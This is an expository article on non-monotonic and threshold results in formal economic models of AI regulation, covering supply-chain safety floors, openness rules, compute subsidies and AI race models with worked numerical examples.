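# Non-monotonic policy conclusions in formal models of AI governance and how robust they are

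## What a non-monotonic policy result is and how a model produces one

A policy result is non-monotonic when strengthening the policy increases an outcome, such as the safety of an AI system, at some levels of strictness and decreases it at others. Researchers have derived several such results from formal models of AI regulation. In one model, a lax safety standard makes products less safe than no standard would, while a strict one makes them safer. Safety therefore follows a U-shape, falling and then rising as the standard gets stricter. An outcome that rises and then falls follows an inverted U.

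Non-monotonic results bear on decisions that governments and companies face in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival firms soon backed the idea, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. The same month, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Other proposals would restrict computing power. Each of these policies can be made stronger or weaker. A weak version is a first step if more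 is always better, but if the effect is non-monotonic, a compromise between a strong rule and no rule may be worse than either.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A formal policy model lists the players (AI developers, states, sometimes a regulator), the choices each can make, the order of moves, and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. Most such models belong to game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

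Suppose two developers each choose between racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means holding capability back so that safety work keeps up. If both pace, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 2. If only one races, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. Racing earns more whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and earn 2, although both could have earned 3. This pair of choices is an equilibrium because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. When players move in turn, modellers usually also require each choice to be the player's best at the moment it is made, given what will follow. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame-perfect.

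If a government fines each racer an amount $f$, racing against a pacing rival yields $4-f$ and pacing yields 3, so pacing becomes the better reply once $f$ exceeds 1. Against a racing rival, racing yields $2-f$ and pacing yields 0, so pacing becomes better only once $f$ exceeds 2. An analyst solves the game at each level of the fine and compares the equilibria, which economists call comparative statics. This method does not cover how the developers move from one equilibrium to another or how long they take.

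In many AI models the outcome of interest is a catastrophe that may strike at any time, so modellers work with its hazard, the rate at which it arrives given that it has not yet happened. If the hazard at time $t$ is $\lambda(t)$, the probability of catastrophe by time $T$ is

$$P = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year, gives a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the earlier months passed safely. Gan also separates state hazard, which accrues with the time a developer spends at a given capability level, from step hazard, which accrues with each advance in capability, so only state hazard accrues during a pause.

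### Four different results

People often use "non-monotonic" or "threshold effect" for four findings that call for different responses from a policymaker.

With everything else fixed, an outcome can follow a U-shape as one policy gets stronger, falling at first and then rising. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. They prove that some weak safety floors on the specialist alone leave the final product less safe than no floor would, which they call backfiring. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) contains an inverted U. In its model, a new technology that nobody ends up using can still change which market rules the regulator picks, so that one side gains and the other loses. Letting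 the regulator ban technologies often makes this manipulation more common at first, and less common only as the number of permitted bans grows.

In a sign reversal, changing another parameter flips the direction of a policy's effect, even though the effect may run steadily in one direction within any single market. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that extra resources per firm can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of competitors is above or below a critical value. The danger here lies in applying a lesson from a market with few firms to one with many, rather than in adopting a half-measure.

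The fine on racing produced a jump between equilibria. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nobody's behaviour. Above 1, mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing, and above 2 only pacing remains (leaving aside strategies that randomise). Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern as hazard rises, with racing alone, then both, then pacing alone. The threshold can also lie in a policy lever, as in *The Suicide Region* (2025), which derives how much private liability for ruin would make waiting worthwhile again for developers in a race. None of these jumps has to involve a move in the wrong direction. Forecasting is difficult in the middle range because the model allows both outcomes and expectations decide between them, so two analysts with the same model and the same numbers can forecast opposite outcomes.

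Finally, the best policy may switch at a cutoff even though every outcome responds smoothly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) compares racing with a moratorium for the country in the lead. If the rival is pausing, the leader does best to pause too when the cost of a disaster, $C$, satisfies

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)P_{lose} - 1.$$

Payoffs are measured in units of the value of winning safely. $W$ is what the leader forfeits if the rival wins, $1-s$ is the chance that a win by racing ends in disaster, $B$ is the boost that racing gives to the odds of winning, and $P_{lose}$ is the chance of losing if both pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $W=2$, the chance of disaster is one in ten, racing doubles the odds of winning, and $P_{lose}=0.4$. The cutoff is then $C=3$. The leader should race at 2.9 and pause at 3.1, but between those points its payoff from racing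 falls only from about 0.208 to 0.193, compared with 0.2 for pausing. The recommendation therefore flips where the choice matters least to the leader. A jump between equilibria is different, because a small change in policy can then alter the outcome a great deal.

### The response that opposes the rule

Most of these results arise because a behavioural response works against a policy's direct effect. For example, a safety floor makes the specialist do more, so the generalist, knowing that the specialist must now comply, can do less. Similarly, some drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, although such responses are usually small compared with the benefit of the safety measure.

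How large the response must be is easiest to see in a toy case. Let a rule of strength $x$ change safety by

$$S(x) = x - k\cdot\min(x,\,0.3).$$

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the safety effort that someone else withdraws. They withdraw $k$ units for every unit the rule adds, until $x$ reaches 0.3 and they have none left.

| Strength of rule, $x$ | Change in safety, $k=2$ | Change in safety, $k=0.8$ |
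|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.36 |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.56 |

With $k=2$, safety falls until $x=0.3$ and regains its starting level only at $x=0.6$, whereas with $k=0.8$ it rises throughout. Each extra unit of rule changes safety by $1-k$ below $x=0.3$ and raises it by a full unit above that point, so a weak rule lowers safety only if the response exceeds the direct effect. Evidence of *some* offsetting behaviour therefore does not establish backfiring, since at $k=0.8$ the response cancels four-fifths of a weak rule's benefit and the rule still improves safety.

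The same equation yields two of the other results. If the rule is fixed at $x=0.2$ and $k$ varies, the effect is $0.2(1-k)$, which changes sign at $k=1$. Now suppose $k=2$ and the regulator can enforce rules only up to some limit. The best policy is no rule if that limit is below 0.6, and the strictest enforceable rule if it is above 0.6.

The opposing effect can arise without anyone changing their behaviour. In Gan's model, slower research lets safety knowledge build up before each capability level, but it also prolongs exposure to the risk at each level. With a constant state hazard, no step hazard, and safety knowledge that grows only with calendar time, slowing down adds danger even if no rival responds.

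### Other numbers and other equations

A result that depends on $k$ exceeding 1 invites the question of how far it survives changes to the model. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, a paper on models of predators and prey, introduced the distinction that philosophers of science now commonly use. Parametric robustness means that a result survives other numbers in the same equations. Structural robustness means that it survives other equations. (They add a further kind, survival under a different modelling technique, such as a simulation of individual agents in place of equations for whole populations.)

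The U-shape in the toy case is parametrically robust over any range of $k$ above 1, but not over a range that extends below 1. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) contains a check of this type. Each of its twelve central risk assessments implies a single equilibrium, and still does when the scale of rewards varies between 0.03 and 1 and the responsiveness of production to AI varies between 0.05 and 0.20.

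A structural check changes the functional form, the mathematical shape that the modeller assumes for a relation. If effort drains away gradually, the response might be $0.3k(1-e^{-x/0.3})$. With $k=2$, the U-shape survives but is much shallower, with safety falling by at most 0.09 and recovering at about $x=0.48$. If instead nobody reacts until the rule reaches 0.2, and effort then drains at the old rate until the same total is gone, safety rises to +0.2, drops below its starting level at $x=0.4$, reaches its minimum of −0.1 at $x=0.5$ and recovers at $x=0.6$. Weak rules then help and middling ones backfire, a pattern that varying $k$ in the original equation could not produce.

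Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also puts a safety floor on the firms that adapt a general-purpose model, and finds that a low floor changes nothing and a higher one never reduces anyone's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's quadratic costs and its omission of downstream competition and a detailed bargaining process. Backfiring is therefore not structurally robust across the two models, but because several assumptions differ at once, the comparison alone cannot show which of them matters.

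It is useful to know which assumptions make a policy backfire in a model. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, distinguish tractability assumptions, which modellers adopt to make the mathematics solvable, from substantial ones, which describe causes in the world. If the backfiring disappeared when only the shape of the cost curve changed, it would look like a by-product of convenient algebra, unless real costs are quadratic. If it disappeared because downstream firms compete, a regulator would know to worry about markets where they don't. Under certain mathematical conditions, a proof can settle the direction of an effect for a whole class of functional forms, so the modeller doesn't have to try them one at a time.

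### Possible, general and true

"Weak regulation can backfire" may mean that it does so in at least one case, for all parameters of a model, or in actual markets. Laufer and colleagues prove claims of the first two kinds. They prove the first with an example in which every cost and revenue parameter equals 1 and a floor of 0.49 on the specialist leaves safety below its unregulated level of 0.5. They also prove that in every game of this type with quadratic costs where both firms receive part of the revenue, *some* floor below the unregulated safety level backfires. This does not mean that every weak floor backfires, so a regulator choosing a particular floor needs to know whether it lies in the harmful range.

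Neither proof shows how often real firms behave this way. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), which simulates companies that learn to exploit regulation, states that its model supports a claim about "sufficient conditions, not a universal prediction". Calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers so that it reproduces chosen facts or judgments, brings a model closer to reality only to the extent that those facts or judgments are sound. Gan takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from another group's worked example and presents the resulting figures as a scenario rather than estimates.

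As Houkes and colleagues argue, robustness across a family of models supports a conclusion about the world only if there is reason to think that the family includes the correct model. In the toy case, finding a U-shape at every value of $k$ from 1.1 to 5 doesn't show whether there is one in a market where the true value is 0.8.

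## Safety standards and openness rules along the AI supply chain

Two firms usually build an AI system that summarises patient notes for a hospital. A generalist trains the underlying model, and a specialist adapts it to medicine. Colorado's AI Act, the EU AI Act and California's failed Senate Bill 1047 all distinguish these roles. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari built their formal model to study which of the two firms should carry the safety duty. They released a first version of their paper in March 2025, and the final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

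### The game between generalist and specialist

In the simplest form of the model, which Laufer and colleagues set out in the first version, safety is the only thing the firms choose. The regulator announces its floors. The generalist then brings the model to safety level $g$ at a cost of $c_0g^2$, and the specialist raises it to $s$ at a cost of $c_1(s-g)^2$. The finished product earns revenue $rs$. The generalist receives a share $\delta$ of this and the specialist receives the rest, so their payoffs are

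$$U_G=\delta rs-c_0g^2,\qquad U_D=(1-\delta)rs-c_1(s-g)^2.$$

Customers pay for safety, each additional unit of safety costs more to produce than the last, and the specialist's safety work adds to the generalist's unit for unit. A floor, or minimum safety standard, on the generalist applies to its own contribution, $g$. The specialist's floor, $\theta$, applies to the safety of the finished product, so it requires $s\ge\theta$ however the two firms divide the work. Neither firm can violate a floor and still sell, but either can decline to participate, in which case both earn nothing.

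In an example with $c_0=c_1=r=1$, the two firms split revenue equally. With no safety floor, the specialist adds safety until the next unit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. It therefore adds 0.25, regardless of how much safety the generalist provided. The generalist faces the same tradeoff and also adds 0.25, so the product has safety 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

A floor on the specialist alone can reduce safety. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must supply all of $\theta$ itself. It will do so as long as its revenue, $\theta/2$, covers its cost, $\theta^2$, which holds up to $\theta=0.5$. The generalist then earns $\theta/2$ without investing, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns without a floor once $\theta$ exceeds 0.375. Floors below 0.375 therefore change nothing. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the generalist stops investing, the specialist supplies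 only the legal minimum, and safety drops from 0.5 to the floor. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where safety falls by about a quarter of its original level.

When the floor $\theta$ is above 0.5, the specialist would rather leave the market than do all the safety work, so the generalist contributes $\theta-\sqrt{\theta/2}$, just enough to keep it in. Safety then equals the floor and exceeds its unregulated level. This continues until $\theta=2$, where the generalist's profit reaches zero, and above that nobody produces. The generalist invests less than its original 0.25 until the floor reaches about 0.93, so many floors that raise safety still move work downstream.

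| Rule | Generalist's investment | Safety of product | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist floor 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist floor 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist floor 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Specialist floor 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist floor 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
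| Floors of 0.5 and 1 on the two firms | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor on the generalist alone never backfires, because nobody upstream can cut back in response. In this example, safety rises one for one with the floor up to about 0.93, where the generalist gives up.

### Why some weak floor always backfires

The example is one case of Laufer and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, which holds for every revenue share strictly between 0 and 1. (The headline of Yildirim's *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (2026) omits the condition that the floor falls on the specialist.) The proof first rules out floors at or above the unregulated level, since any product that meets one is at least as safe as before. It then rules out every case in which the specialist exceeds the floor, because those outcomes were already available without regulation and the generalist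 preferred the unregulated one. A floor can therefore backfire only if the specialist does no more than meet it.

If the floor is just below the unregulated safety level, the generalist loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, yet it saves a substantial part of its own costs. Its payoff is then higher than it would be without regulation, so it cuts back on safety.

The same comparison gives the width of the backfiring band. Without regulation, the generalist invests in safety until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. With quadratic costs, the average unit costs half as much as the last one, so dropping the whole investment saves as much as the generalist would lose if safety fell by half that investment. The generalist will therefore tolerate a fall of up to that size. In the example it invests 0.25, so the band is 0.125 wide. This holds as long as the specialist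 can afford to comply alone.

A generalist with a larger share of revenue invests more, so it has more to withdraw. With the example's costs and revenue, unregulated safety is 0.5 at every share and the band always ends there, but its start depends on the share. For shares up to two-thirds, the band starts at $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{4}$.

| Generalist's share of revenue | Lowest floor that backfires | Largest loss of safety |
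|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.475 | 5% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 67% | 0.333 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.291 | 42% |
| 99% | 0.325 | 35% |

Laufer and colleagues report that the band widens as the generalist's share of revenue rises, but solving the example at very high shares shows that the widening stops at a little over 90 percent. A specialist that keeps only 1 percent of the revenue will walk away rather than do much safety work, so the generalist can't shift much onto it. A regulator assessing whether a given market is at risk would therefore ask how the two firms split revenue and how much of the safety work the generalist does today.

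### Floors on both firms

In the last row of the first table, both firms earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Each unit of safety brings revenue to both firms, but each firm counts only its own share when it decides how much to invest, so together they invest too little. A promise to invest more would not hold, because the specialist moves last and gains by cutting its contribution back to 0.25. The generalist foresees this and doesn't raise its own contribution. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device here because it lets each firm rely on the other.

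Their Theorem 3.2 makes this general for quadratic costs. Set the generalist's floor a small amount $\epsilon$ above its unregulated investment, and the product's floor $2\epsilon$ above unregulated safety, so that each firm does $\epsilon$ more. The changes in payoff are

$$\Delta U_G=\delta r\epsilon-c_0\epsilon^2,\qquad \Delta U_D=(1-\delta)r\epsilon-c_1\epsilon^2.$$

Both are positive when $\epsilon$ is small. Each firm pays for one extra unit of safety and is paid for two.

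In the first version, Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some AI companies openly ask for regulation. The table also supports a less flattering explanation. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces the same safety as the pair of floors, but the generalist earns 0.414 instead of 0.25 and the specialist earns nothing. The generalist's best specialist-only floor is 1.125, which more than doubles its unregulated profit. A generalist that lobbies for strict rules on the companies using its models could be acting entirely in its own interest, and safety would still rise.

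Laufer and colleagues draw a parallel with delivery work. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving firms that deliver for Amazon, which sets strict financial and managerial terms for those contractors and denies liability. Some labour regulators favour "joint employment", which makes both companies responsible for workers, much as the pair of floors places safety duties on both AI companies. The parallel shows that the incentive is plausible, but it includes no measurements comparing safety under a weak rule with safety under no rule.

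### Costs, bargaining and performance

The first version says that the backfiring proof should hold almost unchanged if costs rise with a higher power of investment than the square. It gives no proof of this, and the published version still lists polynomial costs as future work. The reasoning about average and marginal cost supports the claim that backfiring is robust to this change, but it also implies that the effect shrinks as the power rises. If costs rise with the $k$-th power, the average unit of investment costs $1/k$ as much as the last one, so the generalist tolerates a loss of roughly $1/k$ of its investment. With equal costs and shares, the largest loss of safety falls from a quarter under quadratic costs to about an eighth under fourth-power costs.

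Bargaining also shrinks the range of floors that backfire. In the published version, Laufer and colleagues let the firms agree on the revenue split after learning the floors, and solve 49,686 games over a grid of floors and shares. They try three bargaining rules, which maximise the sum of the payoffs, their product, or the smaller of the two. Backfiring occurs under all three, but they describe it as confined to a narrow set of floors with modest effects on safety. In the one-attribute example with a floor of 0.49, the firms maximise their joint payoff by giving the generalist 87.75 percent of the revenue. The specialist's share is then too small for it to comply alone, so the generalist invests 0.245, nearly as much as before. Solving the example for other floors shows that backfiring occurs from about 0.44 to 0.5, a range half as wide as with a fixed equal split.

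The published model also adds performance as a second attribute that customers pay for. Backfiring still occurs with quadratic costs, provided that doing more of one kind of work, safety or performance, does not make the other too much more expensive. With all cost and revenue parameters equal to 1, the coefficient for this interaction must stay below 1. The condition matters because when the generalist cuts its safety work, the specialist has to do more of it. If that crowds out a lot of performance work, the generalist loses revenue and would rather not cut. The published theorem places the backfiring floor just below the generalist's own investment. This looks like a notation error, because such a floor would not bind in the basic example. The argument works for a floor just below the safety of the finished product.

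### When the dip disappears

All these checks assume that the floor applies to the finished product, that either firm's work can replace the other's, and that nobody breaks the rules. The calculations below, which are not in Laufer and colleagues' papers, each re-solve the equal-split example with one assumption changed.

Suppose first that the law requires the specialist to *add* a certain amount of safety, $x$, instead of requiring the finished product to reach a certain level. The specialist then adds $x$ or 0.25, whichever is larger, regardless of how much the generalist invests. The generalist can no longer make the specialist do more by doing less itself, so the dip in safety disappears at every level of strictness. Until $x$ reaches about 0.68, the generalist keeps investing 0.25 and safety is $0.25+\max(x,\,0.25)$, which never falls as $x$ rises. Beyond that point, the generalist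 has to invest more to keep the specialist in the market, so safety rises faster until both firms leave at $x=1$.

The effect of a safety rule therefore depends much on how the regulator words the duty. Limiting the number of errors a medical chatbot may make puts a floor on the product, while requiring the chatbot's maker to run its own clinical tests comes closer to a floor on the maker's contribution. With the second kind of rule, an inspector has to tell real additional work from paperwork, a difficulty that does not appear in the model because it measures safety on one scale.

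The second feature is that the firms' efforts are substitutes. If they are instead perfect complements, so that the product is only as safe as the weaker of the two contributions, the specialist can't make up for a careless generalist. Safety without regulation is then 0.25. Any floor between 0.25 and 0.5 raises it, and higher floors end production. Real safety work probably lies between these two cases. A specialist can filter a model's outputs, but it would struggle to remove a dangerous capability that the generalist trained into the model. Laufer and colleagues also mention evidence that fine-tuning for performance can damage a model's safeguards, in which case the two contributions don't simply add up.

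The results get worse with several specialists. If three separate markets, such as medicine, law and finance, use the same base model, the generalist earns from all three. Without regulation it therefore invests 0.75, each specialist adds 0.25, and all three products have safety 1. A common floor on the specialists backfires if it is set between about 0.63 and 1, with a loss of up to 37 percent.

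If only the medical specialist faces a floor, the floor backfires in medicine only between 0.875 and 1, because a worse base model costs the generalist revenue in law and finance. But the generalist still cuts its investment from 0.75 to 0.5, and the safety of the legal and financial products falls from 1 to 0.75. This happens even at floors between 1 and about 1.3, which make the medical product safer, so evaluating medicine alone would make these floors look successful.

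These three specialists are identical, but real ones differ. Laufer and colleagues illustrate their published model with three different specialists under one floor, and all three products become less safe. In the first version of the paper, a similar illustration shows two of the three products becoming less safe.

Finally, suppose that a specialist that misses the floor can keep selling but expects to pay a fine of 0.001, about half a percent of its unregulated profit. Even this small fine leads the specialist to put in slightly more effort than it would prefer, and the generalist takes advantage of this. Floors between about 0.41 and 0.5 still reduce safety. Floors from 0.5 to about 0.66 raise it, and above that the specialist pays the fine and safety returns to 0.5. Weak enforcement therefore narrows the harmful range only a little, but removes most of the range in which a strict floor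 would help.

Laufer and colleagues also leave competition between generalists to future work. They think it could plausibly reduce backfiring, since specialists could choose a supplier that had invested enough in safety.

### Openness thresholds and the openness trap

Governments can also regulate how much of a model its developer releases, such as its weights, code or training data. The EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, so someone must decide how open a model has to be to qualify. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), Qiu, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this decision with a regulator who sets an openness threshold and a penalty for falling short of it. They find that the base model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a higher threshold has more effect on what its developer releases.

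An invented example shows why the penalty has to be large enough for the openness threshold it enforces. Openness runs from 0 to 1, and a developer prefers 0.3 and loses the square of any departure from it. If the penalty is 0.04, the developer will move by at most 0.2, because $0.2^2=0.04$, so thresholds up to 0.5 work. At a threshold of 0.6, the developer returns to 0.3 and accepts the penalty. Openness therefore follows an inverted U as the threshold rises, but it never falls below its unregulated level. A threshold of 0.6 would require a penalty of 0.09 to be effective. The cutoff depends on the assumption that nobody else reacts to what the developer releases.

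Xu, Wang, Chen and Xie drop that assumption in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Laufer and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper as a case of openness backfiring. Xu and colleagues model two periods and three firms: an established developer, a company that deploys its model, and a new developer that enters later. Openness helps the entrant learn from the established model. It also increases use of that model in the first period, which makes it cheaper to fine-tune in the second and protects the established developer. They call this second effect a data flywheel.

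The developer's preferred openness follows a U-shape in the strength of the flywheel. The developer releases a lot when the flywheel is weak or very strong, and holds back in the middle range to stop the entrant from learning. A transparency mandate can then reduce investment and lower society's economic welfare, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. Two cutoffs in flywheel strength mark the range where the developer holds back, and both exist only because the model has a later entrant who learns from what the developer releases. Neither openness model measures product safety or covers how open release affects a race between developers.

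### Price competition and compute subsidies

Regulators may also want to protect the customers of AI products from high prices or poor quality. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model one generalist that sells fine-tuning and usage of its model to two competing specialists. They study consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay.

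Qian and colleagues consider a policy that strengthens price competition between the specialists. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar outside AI when it required Ticketmaster to show full prices upfront. Lower prices help consumers in an ordinary supply chain, but in this model they also reduce what a specialist earns from improving its product, so it fine-tunes less and quality drops. Qian and colleagues find that the policy benefits consumers only when computing power or data preparation is relatively expensive. A plausible reason is that specialists do little fine-tuning at such costs anyway, so there is less quality to lose.

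Subsidies for computing power, by contrast, benefit consumers only when these costs are relatively low. Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan a year to such subsidies for firms that offer large AI models. Xu and colleagues are more pessimistic about subsidies. In their model, the established developer can adjust its price and openness to capture all of a subsidy meant to spur adoption.

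Both of Qian and colleagues' cost conditions reverse the sign of a policy's effect. In the model, only policies that promote competition on *quality* help consumers at every cost level. One example is stopping companies from exaggerating what their AI products can do. These policies also lower the specialists' profits and raise the generalist's, so specialists have reason to oppose them.

Because the cutoffs are levels of cost, cheaper computing can move a market across them without any change in the law. Qian and colleagues conclude that as compute costs fall, rules that promote price competition may stop working, and subsidies that had no benefit may start to work.

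## What rivals know about each other

When a developer publishes what its systems can do, its rivals learn whether they are ahead or behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race, found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Ten years later, another group added luck to the model and found that public knowledge is often safer than secrecy.

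### A race that the top score always wins

Each team in the model has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. It chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, and its score is $c-s$. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity. At $e=0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

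Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own (private knowledge). In the third, every team knows every team's capability (public knowledge).

With public knowledge, everything depends on the gap $\Delta$ between the top two teams. The runner-up can always overtake by being less safe than the leader by a little more than $\Delta$. That would earn it just under $s-\Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety, while conceding the race earns it $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore be only as safe as the point where these two are equal:

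$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. At that safety level, the runner-up gets 0.05 whether it overtakes or concedes. With the same enmity and a gap of 0.6, the chance of disaster would be 25 percent.

With private knowledge, able teams expect to win and take care, while weak teams cut corners. When there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of $c/(1+e)$, capped at full safety. A dangerous outcome then requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as $1/\mu^2$. With public knowledge, the danger comes from teams being close in ability, and the chance of that falls only as $1/\mu$. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when ability matters a lot.

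Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own strength has little to gain from a small cut in safety. With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=2$, cutting safety by 0.01 from its maximum adds half a percentage point to the team's chance of winning. It also makes a win one percentage point less safe. Since the team wins half the time, that loss averages half a percentage point and cancels the gain.

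The table works out Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| Enmity, $e$ | Importance of ability, $\mu$ | Risk, nobody knows | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the rows with enmity of 0.5, telling each team its rival's capability reduces risk when $\mu$ is below about 1.67 and increases it above that. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper, but state without qualification in the abstract that more information means more danger. In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) draw policy lessons only if the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

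The other findings are less surprising. Risk rises with enmity and falls with $\mu$ in every condition. Adding teams also raises risk, unless knowledge is private and ability matters enough, in which case it lowers risk. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent at $\mu=1$ but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent at $\mu=4$.

### Adding luck

Because the top score always wins in the model, a team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere, identified this sudden jump as the source of the race to the bottom and replaced it with odds that change smoothly. A developer then has to weigh the percentage loss in safety against the percentage gain in its chance of winning. Suppose that moving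 some staff from safety to capabilities lowers its chance of building a safe system by 2 percent and raises its chance of winning by 4 percent, each relative to its current level. The move is worthwhile only if the developer values a rival's victory at less than half of what it expects from its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) built a full model along these lines in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their players are two states, and they replace the cliff with a contest function, a formula that turns performance into a chance of winning. If the states' performances (capability minus safety) are $k_1$ and $k_2$, state 1 wins with probability

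$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}.$$

The parameter $m$ is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 57 percent chance of winning when $m=3$, 65 percent when $m=6$ and 88 percent when $m=20$. In the limit as $m$ goes to infinity, the leader is certain to win and the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Luck changes the behaviour of well-matched rivals most. If two states know they are equally capable, solving the equations of the model with luck gives each a safety level of $2/(me)$, or full safety if that exceeds 1. In the original model, the same two states take no precautions. The next table gives solutions to the public-knowledge race for enmity of 0.9. Its last row averages over all possible capability gaps when $\mu=1.44$, the value Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their main illustration.

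| Capability gap | Risk, $m=3$ | Risk, $m=6$ | Risk, $m=20$ | Risk, certain victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 63% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 56% | 73% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 40% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 17% | 14% | 0% |
| Average | 18% | 44% | 55% | 49% |

With luck involved, cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning by less, so both states take more care. But luck also lets the laggard, which takes less care than the leader, sometimes win, so lopsided races are more dangerous than they were when victory was certain. As decisiveness increases, average risk rises and then falls slightly.

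### Why openness can become safer

Revealing capabilities can also raise or lower risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the larger effect depends on decisiveness. As luck becomes more important, rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful. When knowledge is private, no state learns that the race is lopsided, so weak states keep taking risks. With $e=0.9$ and $\mu=1.44$, they find that public knowledge is safer when $m$ is below 6 and private knowledge is safer when it is above 6.

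Several of the original findings still hold in the new model. Enmity raises risk in all three conditions, and states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that do. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), also reports that risk never rises with $\mu$. But public knowledge is no longer always the most dangerous condition when rivals are hostile and ability matters.

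However, the two conditions being compared differ in how luck works as well as in what the states know. In the public race, luck acts on performance, after both states have chosen their safety. The proof for the private race, given in the draft, instead adds luck to the rival's capability and lets the rival's safety depend on that luck. The table below compares the published formula for private knowledge with a numerical solution, found in neither paper, in which luck acts on performance in both conditions.

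| Decisiveness | Risk, nobody knows | Risk, private (published formula) | Risk, private (luck on performance) | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m=3$ | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| $m=6$ | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| Certain victory | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

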